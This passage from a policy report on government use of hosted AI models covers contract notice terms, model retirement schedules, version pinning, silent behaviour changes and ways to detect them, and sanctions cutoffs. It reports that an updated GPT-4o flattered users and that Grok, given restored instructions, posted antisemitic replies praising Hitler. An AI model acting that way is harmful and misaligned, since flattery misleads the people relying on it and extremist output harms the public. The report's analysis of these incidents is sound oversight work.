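The March draft required a contractor to give 30 days' written notice before a planned material change to the AI systems it had disclosed, and before adding or materially changing an AI provider. Neither Will nor Zava describes such a duty in the final text. If GSA dropped it, an integrator might swap one company's model for another with no fixed period of advance notice, as long as it made reasonable efforts to let the agency try the new model first.

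The word "identifying" also gives contractors a reason not to test. An integrator that tests its product every week will find declines and have to report them, while one that never tests can truthfully say it identified none. GSA could remove this incentive by requiring contractors to test regularly and share the results. Until then, the agency's best protection is its right to run benchmarks itself, which works only if it has prepared a set of graded cases and assigned someone to run them.

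## Model retirement schedules and what version pinning secures

Even if a contractor fully complies with the GSA clause, the agency gets only as much time before a model is retired as the provider allows. Providers set that time in public retirement policies, and it differs by months between providers. Pinning a version can keep the agency from being switched to newer releases until then, but it can't change the retirement date.

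### The retirement of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic told developers on September 30, 2026 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would retire on November 30, and it now lists the model as retired. The company gave 61 days' notice, one day more than its minimum. The date in the model's identifier is September 29, 2025, so the version lasted about 14 months.

Anthropic has sometimes given much longer notice. It gave about six months' notice for two rounds of retirements announced in the first half of 2025, and 76 and 114 days for two more announced later that year. All six announcements since December 2025 have given between 60 and 62 days. An agency should plan on the minimum, even though some earlier models had longer notice.

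The end date also depended on who supplied the model.

| Supplier of Sonnet 4.5 | Notice began | End date | Length of notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | July 31, 2026 | September 1, 2026 | 32 days |
| Anthropic | September 30, 2026 | November 30, 2026 | 61 days |
| Amazon Bedrock, most regions | October 8, 2026 | April 8, 2027 | 182 days |

An agency that buys a model through an integrator can lose a version that its maker still supports. GitHub (2026), which builds several companies' models into its Copilot programming assistant, dropped Sonnet 4.5 three months before Anthropic did and suggested Sonnet 5 as a replacement. *Scheduled for Retirement*, from the German IT company T-Systems, lists November 30, 2026 as the last day for Sonnet 5, although Anthropic does not plan to retire that model before June 30, 2027. Retirement information can also differ between one company's own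 services. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a customer on Google's forum asks why one Google service lists no shutdown date for that model while another lists October 20, 2026.

In early November, US government customers of AWS had no end date for Sonnet 4.5 in GovCloud, AWS's separate set of regions for government and other regulated work. AWS had raised the model's default limits there 25-fold in February, according to its *Amazon Bedrock increases default quotas for Anthropic’s Claude Sonnet 4.5 model* (2026). The April 2027 end date does not cover GovCloud, but AWS warns that a region's absence from the list "doesn't mean the model will stay available there indefinitely." Claude 3 Haiku ended in GovCloud on the same day as in AWS's main commercial regions, so an agency would be unwise to count on more time.

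### What the companies commit to

The table compares the written terms of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Cloud and Microsoft. It also includes Amazon's Bedrock because it offers more time. The Google Cloud and commercial Azure terms are from May 2026, and the Azure Government terms are from June.

| Service | Minimum notice | Minimum life of a version | At retirement | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
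| Anthropic | 60 days | About a year, as a tentative date | Requests fail | None offered |
| OpenAI | 6 months; 3 for specialized models; as little as 2 weeks for previews | None stated | Requests fail | Dedicated capacity for some customers |
| Google Cloud | None stated | None stated | Requests fail | None offered |
| Azure | 60 days | 18 months, less for some models | Automatic upgrade or failure, depending on the setup | None |
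| Azure Government | 60 days, with a reminder at 30 | 18 months from the commercial launch | Automatic upgrade if a matching replacement exists | Enough for a 30-day overlap |
| Bedrock, models launched before September 7, 2026 | 6 months | 12 months | Requests fail | By private arrangement with the provider |

Anthropic's promise of 60 days' notice before retiring a model covers "publicly released models", which appears to exclude Claude Gov. The Pentagon has little need for that promise for copies Anthropic can't switch off, but an agency using a special model on someone else's servers would need it.

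OpenAI's six months' notice is the longest fixed period among the model makers, but it recently gave some customers only three. On October 14, 2026, it announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on January 14, 2027. OpenAI allows itself to give shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but it cited none in its schedule. It also gives only three months for specialized variants, but neither model looks like one. In a thread on the OpenAI Developer Forum, a user complained of a shutdown "without required notice". An agency would need the six months written into its contract to enforce them.

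Microsoft fixes the retirement date on the day a model launches, so an Azure customer knows the deadline from the start. But Microsoft names the successor only 90 to 120 days before the old version ends, reasoning that an earlier choice might no longer be the best model available. This is sensible, though a customer with 18 months' warning can spend only the last three or four months testing the official replacement.

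Microsoft's separate policy for Azure Government counts the 18 months from a version's commercial launch, so if the version reaches the government cloud six months later, an agency gets only a year of it. Microsoft expects government customers to start testing a replacement in the commercial cloud, where it arrives about 60 days sooner. An office that is allowed to process claim files only in the government cloud would have to run those early tests with invented files.

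The replacement model can also differ between commercial and government customers. When Microsoft retired an early version of GPT-4o on March 31, 2026, it moved commercial customers on one type of service to GPT-5.1 and government customers to GPT-4.1. Microsoft did not offer GPT-5.1 on that type of commercial service before the upgrade, so those customers could try it beforehand only on another type.

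Microsoft's schedules don't always follow its stated policy that retirement dates in the government cloud match the commercial ones. In May 2026, it listed October 14, 2027 as the government retirement date for GPT-4.1, a year after the commercial date it listed in June. The extra year would help an agency a great deal, but the agency should get written confirmation before relying on it.

### How pinning works

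To use a hosted model, a program sends the provider a request containing the instructions, the text, and a field that names the model. An office that pins Sonnet 4.5 puts `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` in that field, and the provider's servers run the request on that version's weights. If the program names an alias, such as `gemini-flash-latest`, the provider decides which version handles the request. Google pointed that alias at a preview model in January 2026 and at Gemini 3.5 Flash in May, so an office using it would have changed models twice without editing anything.

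Pinning can also give customers more time. OpenAI retired the alias `chatgpt-4o-latest` in February 2026, but VentureBeat reported that other versions of GPT-4o would remain available. Customers who had pinned one of the two dated versions still on OpenAI's list got about eleven more months.

A customer can't always tell a pinned version from an alias by its name. Anthropic leaves the date out of its newer identifiers, such as `claude-sonnet-5-5`, but says that the weights behind each one stay the same. Google uses similar names but doesn't always keep the same model behind them. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on August 13, 2026. On October 8, 56 days later, it deprecated the model and began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash, so a program set to use 3.7 would have kept running but received its answers from 3.8. Google's release notes contain no earlier warning, although the company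 may have emailed customers.

Google has since done this with more important models. On September 18 it told users that its Gemini 2.5 models were "not deprecated" and would run "until further notice". It gave notice for Gemini 2.5 Pro 45 days later, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects Google's announcements. Since December 1, requests for that model have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash, at that model's prices and with different rules for calling tools. On December 15, Google will also redirect requests for Gemini 4 Argon, which it called its most capable model at its release on October 13, after nine weeks in service and two weeks' notice. Argon's successor costs the same per unit of text but can use more text to reason, so each request may take longer and cost more.

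For most government work, it is better for a service to fail than to switch models without notice. If the benefits office's program stops, someone will probably investigate, but if it keeps producing summaries with an untested model, caseworkers may not notice for weeks. Azure lets many customers choose between three settings. The first upgrades the model when Microsoft adopts a new default version, the second upgrades it when the current version expires, and the third never upgrades it, so the service stops when the version is retired. The office should choose the third and put the retirement date in several people's calendars.

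### What pinning leaves open

The provider of a pinned model still controls the filters, the serving software and the hardware. Microsoft says that its security patches to the serving software don't affect a model's output, which is a stronger claim than Anthropic makes about its own serving software. Serving faults have changed a pinned model's answers before, so an agency needs its own tests whichever company it uses. Providers can also change how they count tokens, the fragments of words in which they measure use. After upgrading its infrastructure, Google Cloud told customers to expect higher token counts because the old system had undercounted some parts of a request.

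The interface that programs use to send requests to a model has its own versions. In the version dated October 21, 2026, Anthropic removed three settings that control how randomly a model picks its words, including temperature. A program that uses this version and still sends a temperature gets an error, whichever model it names. Earlier versions still accept the setting for older models. An office that had set a low temperature to get more consistent summaries would have to pin both the interface and the model to keep that setting, and would lose it anyway on moving to Sonnet 5.5.

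A vendor can retire the tools around a model while the model itself remains available. OpenAI set November 30, 2026 as the end date for its testing dashboard, for Agent Builder, which customers used to assemble agents, and for a feature that stored reusable prompts on its servers. An office that kept its prompts there would have had to move them into its own code, even if its pinned model had months left.

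Once AWS has announced an end date for a model on Bedrock, existing customers may lose access to it after 15 days without using it. A pinned fallback is meant to sit idle, so an agency should send it a few test requests every week.

Retirement lists can leave out the version a customer pinned. In a reply to *Deprecation notice*, a 2026 shutdown announcement on OpenAI's forum, a developer complained that the list included the alias `gpt-4-turbo` but not the dated version behind it. Customers who had pinned that version could not tell whether it would be shut down.

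### Sixty-one days and a federal approval

The benefits office needs 21 weeks (147 days) to prepare. If it had started when Anthropic announced Sonnet 4.5's retirement, it would have finished on February 24, 2027, 86 days late.

The office could have met the deadline by starting before the announcement. Anthropic's tentative retirement dates fall about a year after release, so Sonnet 5 was released around June 30, 2026. An office that began testing that day would have finished on November 24, six days before the deadline. For slow organizations, the release of a plausible successor is therefore the useful signal to start testing. OpenAI's and Bedrock's six months would also cover the 147 days, but the 30-day overlap in Azure Government falls far short.

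The time an agency needs for approval also reduces how long it can use the new model. If the provider guarantees a version for *L* days and the agency needs *A* days before it can start using that version, the agency can count on *L* − *A* days of use. With a guaranteed year and 147 days of preparation, the benefits office gets 218 days, and it must spend much of that time preparing to move to the next version.

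The Pentagon took between 195 and 220 days to replace Claude, in a hurry and with senior officials pushing. At that pace, a model guaranteed to stay available for a year would be usable for 145 to 170 days. Joe Saunders of RunSafe Security expected certification to take at least 12 months, in which case approval would come at about the time the model's maker was free to retire it.

These comparisons are probably too pessimistic for an ordinary upgrade. The Pentagon was changing suppliers, some of them new to its classified networks, whereas an agency moving from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 5.5 on the same cloud keeps most of the system it has already approved. Its security staff might need to review only the change. The agency would still have to test how well the new model does its work, because the model's answers can differ even when little else has changed.

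### Why providers retire versions, and what more time would cost

Anthropic says it retires models "to ensure capacity for new model releases". Google also cited capacity in September when it closed the Gemini 2.5 models to new users. A model's weights have to be in the memory of expensive chips before it can answer anything, so even a version that few people use needs enough chips to hold it. Those chips can't serve a new model at the same time.

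Maintenance adds to the expense, since engineers have to keep each old version working as the hardware and software around it change. Old versions can also have flaws that make a provider want to retire them. OpenAI exempts safety and compliance cases from its notice periods, and Microsoft reserves the right to make an emergency retirement when it finds a security or compliance problem. An agency should want a dangerous model withdrawn quickly, but neither company sets a minimum notice for such cases. Pinning does not prevent these withdrawals, so an agency would need a fallback to continue its work.

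Limited capacity is a good reason to charge more for an old model, but a weaker one for withdrawing it. Suppose one server with eight AI chips could handle the benefits office's requests, at an illustrative $30 an hour. Running it continuously for another 12 weeks would cost 12 × 7 × 24 × $30, or about $60,000. Processing claims by hand for those 12 weeks would cost the office $1.44 million, at two lost hours per caseworker per day. Even if the provider charged ten times the cost of the server, the office would pay less than half that amount.

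The actual price might be much higher. A large model could need several servers, with others in reserve, and the provider would have to keep engineers available for one customer. During a chip shortage, the provider would also want at least what the chips could earn running its newest model. But it can include all these costs in a quote, and the office can then decide whether to accept it.

Some companies already sell extra time on a retiring model. On Bedrock, the last three months of an older model's life are a period of "public extended access", when the model's maker sets the price and AWS tells customers to expect an increase. For Sonnet 4.5, this period starts on January 8, 2027. AWS must announce the date and any new price at least three months ahead, which gives an agency enough time to find the money. OpenAI says some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity after a shutdown.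 AWS's *Model lifecycle*, which covers models launched since September 7, 2026, also allows private arrangements between a customer and the model's provider. Microsoft, however, says its retirement dates "aren't extendable".

Companies have changed model retirement dates when they wanted to. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* record that in September 2026 Google postponed the end of an image model by more than five months. OpenAI (2026) explains that it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT and then restored it because some paying users said they needed more time to move their work. If a company will extend access to a model that consumers use for creative brainstorming, an agency that pays benefits has a reasonable case for an extension too. The agency would do better to negotiate the option to extend, and its price, when it signs the contract, since it will have very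 little bargaining power two months before a shutdown.

### Why preserved weights don't preserve service

Anthropic acknowledges that retiring models has downsides. Users must move to new versions, and researchers can no longer compare models over time. The company also sees risks to safety and to "model welfare", meaning the models' possible interests. It has committed to preserving its models' weights for the long term and hopes to make past models publicly available again "at some point".

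Anthropic also interviews models before retiring them and keeps the transcripts. In a trial, Claude Sonnet 3.6's answers about its retirement were mostly neutral but included a request for more guidance for users attached to particular models. Anthropic then published a support page for people moving between versions. The page might comfort a user who misses an old model, but it doesn't let an agency keep running that model.

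Preserved weights are files in storage. Before the model could answer a caseworker's request, Anthropic would have to load the weights onto suitable chips with compatible serving software and restore the filters and tools the office had tested. The office would also need a contract and a current security approval. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights, but it has not promised to put the model back into service for a customer who asks.

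The model's files could still matter to a government years later. Suppose a claimant appeals in 2028 against a refusal that rested on a bad summary Sonnet 4.5 wrote in October 2026. A reviewer might want to give the model the same claim file and see whether it repeats the mistake. Only Anthropic could arrange that, probably on different software. The model's answers also vary from run to run, so one new summary would prove little. The office would do better to save the original summary on the day the model writes it, together with the claim file, the prompt and the exact model identifier.

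## Behavior changes under an unchanged model name, and how to detect them

In 2025 OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic each had to explain why a model had started behaving badly under the same name as before. OpenAI had changed the weights, xAI had changed the instructions, and Anthropic's servers were faulty. Version pinning guards only against new weights, so an agency that had pinned its model could still have had the other two problems.

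### GPT-4o begins to flatter its users

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI replaced the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT with a new version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the new version as "noticeably more sycophantic". Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A caseworker who asked such a model whether a file supported refusing a claim would be more likely to get a yes if they seemed to want one.

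OpenAI trains each update partly by scoring the model's answers and rewarding the better ones. For this update, it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It had tested this change and several others separately, and each looked like an improvement. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited the flattery.

Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's test sets, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their impression. It released the model because of the good test results and user feedback, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

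By Sunday, April 27, user feedback and OpenAI's own monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours, so some users had the flattering model for about five days. OpenAI gave them no advance notice because it expected the change to be subtle, and it included few details in the release notes. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

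### Old instructions return to Grok

Grok, xAI's chatbot, replies to posts on the social network X. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, 2025, xAI updated some of the code that feeds the bot, and the update restored discarded instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the lines that xAI blamed. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and others told it to match the tone of a post and reply like a human. Grok also matched the tone of extremist posts in threads, and on July 8 it produced antisemitic replies and praised Hitler.

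xAI noticed the replies that morning, when anyone on X could see them, and disabled the bot after the update had been live for 16 hours. Its staff traced the cause with ablations, which means removing parts of the instructions and comparing the results. The company explained itself late that Friday and published the new system prompt. Users had no warning of the change, and xAI apparently did not realize that it was making one.

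Wccftech quotes xAI as saying that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", so pinning the weights would not have helped. Advance notice would not always have been possible either, because a company can't announce a change that it doesn't know an employee is about to make. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) counts three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt reached Grok's users on X, and xAI blamed rogue employees for two of them.

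### Faults in the servers behind Claude

Anthropic's trouble began on August 5, 2025, and involved three separate faults. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) explains that the first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer documents. It affected 0.8 percent of that model's requests at first. On August 29 Anthropic changed how it spread requests across its servers, and two days later the share peaked at 16 percent. Because the routing was "sticky", a user whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to have later requests sent there too.

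The other two faults arrived on August 25 and 26, though the model's weights had not changed. A wrong setting on one type of chip occasionally made an unsuitable word very likely, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers. A bug in the compiler, the software that translates code for the chips, disrupted the step where the system shortlists the most likely next words.

Users noticed the decline before Anthropic did. The company's evaluations missed it, its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and the three overlapping faults produced contradictory complaints. The earliest entry in Anthropic's status report on the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), is dated September 9, 35 days after the first fault began. Anthropic had opened an investigation the week before. It thanked users for detailed reports that helped it isolate the bugs. The routing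 fault had ended on September 4, after 30 days, but fixes for the three faults continued across platforms until September 18.

How much the fault affected a customer depended on which service it used to access the model. Anthropic found that about 30 percent of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server, but on Google Cloud the fault affected fewer than 0.0004 percent of requests. An agency that read about the incident in September would have needed to know which service it used, and preferably what share of its requests were affected, before deciding which work to check.

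### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

The best-documented incident of 2026 also involved Anthropic, but this time the problem was in the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints about its programming tool to three changes.

| Change | Made | Reversed or fixed | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model reasons | March 4 | April 7 | 34 days |
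| Clearing old reasoning from idle sessions, with a bug that kept clearing it | March 26 | April 10 | 15 days |
| An instruction to keep answers short | April 16 | April 20 | 4 days |

Anthropic told users about the lower reasoning default in a message inside the product. Its own tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits, which it considered a good trade until users objected. It had also spent several weeks testing the instruction to keep answers short and found no decline. A broader set of tests, run after the complaints, showed a 3 percent drop.

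The bug in the second change passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments hid it from Anthropic's staff. InfoQ (2026) reports that one customer, Stella Laurenzo, analyzed 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls, far more evidence than most customers could assemble, and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything she reported, but the symptoms match closely.

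Programs that called Claude through Anthropic's API were not affected, so an agency could have tested the model through the API every day and found nothing wrong while its programmers struggled with Claude Code.

### What the 2023 study of GPT-4 measured

People complained that models had got worse before any of these incidents, and those complaints were also hard to check. Chen, Zaharia and Zou, of Stanford and Berkeley, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). In the first version of the study, they asked both versions of the model whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6 percent in March to 2.4 percent in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

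All 500 numbers in the study's test were prime, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 100 percent. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor added 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. They found that neither version of GPT-4 really did the arithmetic, since the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". They concluded that OpenAI's later training had changed the model's behavior, and that the study was not evidence of lost ability.

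Chen and colleagues then revised the test to include 500 composite numbers, and accuracy still fell, from 84.0 to 51.1 percent. The choice of numbers probably explains much of the disagreement. The critics left out composites with small factors, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random. Many of the random ones are even or end in 5, and the March version could spot these easy cases.

The critics were right about ability, but an agency also has to care about behavior. The study also found that GPT-4's code ran directly 52 percent of the time in March and 10 percent in June. The critics pointed out that the June version had only added text around the code, and that nobody had checked whether the code was correct. But if the benefits office copies a model's output straight into an electronic form, a few added words can stop the form from working. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, and say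 that a change in behavior can look much the same to a user as a loss of ability.

The study compared two dated versions that OpenAI offered side by side. It is evidence about what happens when an alias moves to a new version, but not about whether a single dated version stays the same.

### Fixed test sets and repeated runs

The simplest way for an office to detect a change is to keep a set of old cases with agreed answers and rerun them on a schedule. Chishti and colleagues recommend splitting the cases by type of risk and giving each type its own pass mark. A single average could hide a failure in one type if results for the others improved. In their example, a new version must pass more than 95 percent of the tests on database code, produce the required format every time, and cause no security violations.

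They offer these marks as illustrations and admit that nobody has a principled way to set them. For the benefits office, the electronic form's format might need a perfect score, since one malformed record can stop a claim, while some clumsy sentences in the letters could be acceptable.

Each case should run several times, because a model can pass once and fail on the next attempt. In Chishti and colleagues' trial, code that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for a database passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. They suspected a silent infrastructure change, which is possible, but they ran each prompt only three to five times, too few to rule out ordinary variation.

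Repeating a test can also create false confidence. If an office runs 200 claims five times each, it has 1,000 answers but only 200 claims, and the model tends to get a hard claim wrong every time. The usual correction is to divide the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of runs per claim and r is the correlation between runs of the same claim. With five runs and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 3, so the 1,000 answers give about as much information as 333 independent ones.

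### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the office's model passes 90 percent of test claims, and the office wants to know if a new version has fallen to 85 percent. It draws a separate sample for each version, accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, and wants an 80 percent chance of catching a real fall. The number of claims it needs for each version is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 680

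The 1.96 comes from the accepted risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the desired chance of detection. The second bracket measures how much the results vary by chance. Because the last term is the square of the fall, smaller falls take many more claims to detect. Detecting a fall from 90 to 87.5 percent would take about 2,500 claims per version.

Grading 680 claims for one version costs the office $40,800, at $60 a claim. With 200 claims per version, the office would catch a five-point fall about one time in three, but it could reliably detect a ten-point fall.

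The office needs fewer claims if it gives the same ones to both versions and concentrates on those whose results changed. If 6 percent of claims go from pass to fail and 1 percent go from fail to pass, about 220 claims are enough to detect the same five-point fall. This method requires saved answers from the old version, and it works less well if many claims change in both directions.

A weekly test at the 5 percent level would also produce two or three false alarms a year, so the office should repeat the test with new claims before complaining to its supplier.

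### Rare but serious failures

A test of 680 claims can miss the errors that do the most harm. Suppose an update makes the model leave out the date of an eviction in 1 of every 1,000 summaries. The office produces 1,000 summaries a day, so about one claimant a day could lose a home because nobody treated the claim as urgent. But the pass rate would fall by only a tenth of a percentage point, and the test would have about an even chance of including no such error.

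If the new version makes a particular mistake in 1 of every 1,000 claims, the office would need to grade about 3,000 claims, at a cost of $180,000, to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it even once. If the old version sometimes made the same mistake, the office would need more claims. Showing that the rate had doubled from 1 to 2 in 1,000 would take about 23,500 claims per version.

A targeted test needs far fewer files. Suppose 1 file in 50 mentions an eviction date and the new version misses 5 percent of those dates, which gives the same overall error rate of 1 in 1,000. A test with 60 such files has a 95 percent chance of catching the error. The office can grade the results quickly because it only has to look for a date. This works only if someone thought of eviction dates beforehand, just as OpenAI would have needed to think of testing for flattery.

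Sticky routing would also have made the Claude faults difficult to catch. When the routing fault affected 0.8 percent of requests, a test of 680 claims would have included five or six affected ones on average. But the test account might have kept reaching healthy servers while some caseworkers kept reaching faulty ones. A larger test from the same account would not have solved this, so an office should send its test claims from several accounts and at different times of day.

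### Comparing distributions of answers

Another way to detect changes is to test whether two sets of answers could have come from the same model, without grading the answers. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collect many answers to the same prompts from a hosted service and a reference copy, then measure how much the two sets differ, mostly by comparing the text position by position. With about 10 answers per prompt, their test typically caught 77.4 percent of the distortions they tried. They applied it to four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 of 31 commercial services gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights.

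That study had a known original to compare with, because anyone can download Llama. The benefits office can't download Claude or ChatGPT, so it would have to collect its own reference answers while it was satisfied with the model. It could then detect later changes, but it couldn't tell whether the service already differed from the version its provider tested when it collected those answers.

The method also often misses small changes. Cai, Shi and colleagues, in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), tried it on quantized models, whose weights a provider has rounded to save memory. For smaller models, the test usually detected the quantized version about 5 percent of the time, no better than guessing. The test also reported differences between copies of the same model running on different serving software.

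### Monitoring token probabilities

Some services will return the logarithms of the highest probabilities that a model gives to possible next tokens, and Chauvin and colleagues found a very cheap way to use them. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the probabilities of the likeliest candidates. These numbers vary slightly even between identical requests, partly because other customers' requests affect how the servers do the arithmetic. So the researchers average each token's value over a group of earlier requests and a group of later ones, and then calculate:

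S = the average, over all tokens, of |earlier mean − later mean|

To decide whether S, the difference between the two groups, is too large to be chance, the test shuffles the requests between the groups many times and counts how often the shuffled groups differ by as much. The method was tested on 290 altered versions of five small open models, with some alterations as slight as a single step of extra training.

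| Method | Detection score (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions with known answers | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparing distributions of answers | 0.670 | $146 |
| Token probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |

These costs are based on GPT-4.1 prices and exclude staff time. They are low enough that the researchers could check 189 services from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. The researchers found 37 suspected changes. None were in the 19 services they tracked at OpenAI, which is modest evidence that OpenAI keeps its versions stable. They did detect a change in the version of GPT-4o served by Microsoft's Azure, so a cloud company's copy of a model may change when the developer's own does not.

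The changes remain suspected because nobody confirmed them. When the researchers asked four of the providers about earlier cases, two did not reply and two said they could not share details, though one of the latter, Nebius, added that it makes changes regularly.

Only 23 percent of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned token probabilities. The same group's later paper, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), presents a method that needs only the model's answers. It searches for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely. At the lowest temperature, the setting with the least randomness, the model sometimes returns one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change in the weights can break the tie, and the model then returns the same token every time.

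The method sends each of five such prompts three times. If nothing has changed and the ties are exact, the three answers to one prompt will match by chance a quarter of the time, but this will happen for all five prompts in only about one in a thousand checks. The method was about as accurate as the best alternative that uses only answers, at a thirtieth of the cost. Over 23 days, it found lasting changes in 8 of 53 services. One matched a changelog entry from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one.

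This approach may be hard to use on the models agencies care about most. The researchers mainly tested cheap services, and they could not monitor two services that hid the model's reasoning because they could not see the first token. The method also needs a very low temperature, so it would not work on a service that doesn't let customers control that setting.

Neither method shows whether a change matters to the office. A harmless server update can set off an alarm, while a filter that blocks files about domestic violence probably wouldn't change the answer to "x". The cheap check works best as an early warning. When it detects a change, the office runs its own claims through the model. The office also runs them on a schedule in case the check misses a change.

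An agency may need the provider's permission to test a model. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine providers have terms that either ban benchmarking or restrict competing uses so broadly that they discourage benchmarking. They also found no provider that lets an outsider confirm that the model answering a request is the one described in its published safety tests. Such a check is technically possible, since the hosting company Replicate labels each version with a code computed from its contents, which customers can check later.

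### What a provider can know before release

Before each deliberate change, the provider knew which component it was changing, when and why, and which tests it had run. OpenAI knew that it had added a reward based on user ratings and that some of its expert testers had doubts. Anthropic knew that it was lowering the reasoning default and limiting the length of answers. A duty to give notice could require providers to disclose all of this before the change.

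A notice requirement could not oblige the provider to predict every effect of a change. OpenAI did not know that its model would flatter people, and Anthropic did not know that it had a compiler bug. Tests can also miss a decline, as they did with the instruction to keep answers short. The notice should therefore list the tests the provider ran. If none of them involved summarizing claim files, the benefits office would know to test that itself.

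Abraham and Bucknall propose that providers log every change to a system prompt, filter, router, tokenizer or reasoning budget within a fixed period. They would require a full new evaluation only when a change shifts a model's abilities or refusals beyond a set threshold. The log has a practical advantage over a duty to report "material" changes, because nobody has to decide what is material before writing an entry. The log would be long, but software could read it and start the office's tests automatically. Only two of the nine providers now publish a machine-readable changelog.

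Accidental changes need a different rule because a provider can only report them after discovering them. The GSA clause gives contractors seven days to give notice after identifying a decline, so Anthropic's public notice in September 2025 might have complied even though it came five weeks after the first fault. A better rule would also require providers to test the live service regularly, which Anthropic has since promised to do, and to tell each customer when the fault began and which of that customer's requests were affected. A list of request times and server types would often be enough, and engineers could compile it without reading any claim files. The office could then recheck a few hundred summaries instead of a month's work.

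Government customers could also receive changes later than everyone else. Anthropic has said it will use gradual rollouts and waiting periods for changes to Claude Code that might make it less capable, so delays are feasible for at least that product. A two-week delay would have spared an agency the flattering version of GPT-4o, the Grok instructions and the limit on the length of Claude's answers, because the companies reversed all three within days. The bug that cleared Claude's reasoning would still have reached the agency, one day before Anthropic fixed it. Corrections and security patches would have to skip the delay, and the provider would need to run two configurations at once. It could reasonably charge for that.

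## Services cut off across borders and the case for holding the weights

A change log or a delayed rollout helps an agency only while its provider is free to keep serving it. A government can order the provider to stop, and the agency may be in another country with no say in the order. In 2025 two Microsoft customers lost ordinary office services after governments imposed sanctions. In June 2026 a US order shut off two frontier models worldwide, and several governments began to ask whether to run models on their own machines.

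### The prosecutor's email account

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. Such sanctions generally bar American companies from providing services to the person named. By May, Khan had lost access to his email and bank accounts, according to *Trump’s sanctions on ICC’s chief prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work* (2025), an Associated Press story published by PBS.

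Court staff said Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had to move to Proton Mail, a Swiss service (Quell, 2025, *Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work*). Microsoft did not comment at the time. It later denied the report and said the court itself had moved Khan's email to Proton, according to Digital Watch's *Microsoft allegedly blocked the email of the Chief Prosecutor*, which cites DataNews for the denial.

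In both the staff's version and Microsoft's, Khan stopped using the service because of the sanctions, so the difference between them matters less to an agency making plans. If the staff are right, Microsoft cut off an official of an international court because the company's home government had sanctioned him. If Microsoft is right, the court gave up a working account, presumably because it expected to lose it.

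### Nayara Energy

Nayara Energy, which is partly owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft, runs a large oil refinery in India. The European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara on July 18, 2025, and Microsoft then suspended its services to the company. In a statement quoted in The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025), Nayara said it could not access its own data even though it had paid for its licenses in full.

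Neither Microsoft's home government nor Nayara's had ordered the suspension. Nayara blamed Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of the EU's rules, according to WorldECR's *EU-sanctioned Indian refiner sues Microsoft over service suspension* (2025). A provider that operates in many countries has to consider the sanctions of all of them, so an agency can lose a service because of sanctions imposed by neither its own government nor the provider's.

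Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, which issued a notice to Microsoft on July 28. Microsoft restored email, Teams and cloud tools on July 30, shortly before a hearing. Nayara then dropped the case (Thyagarajan, *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*), so the court never decided whether Microsoft had been entitled to cut off the services. Microsoft said it was discussing "service continuity" with the EU (Lokmat Times, *Microsoft restores services to Russian oil firm Nayara Energy after court case*, 2025).

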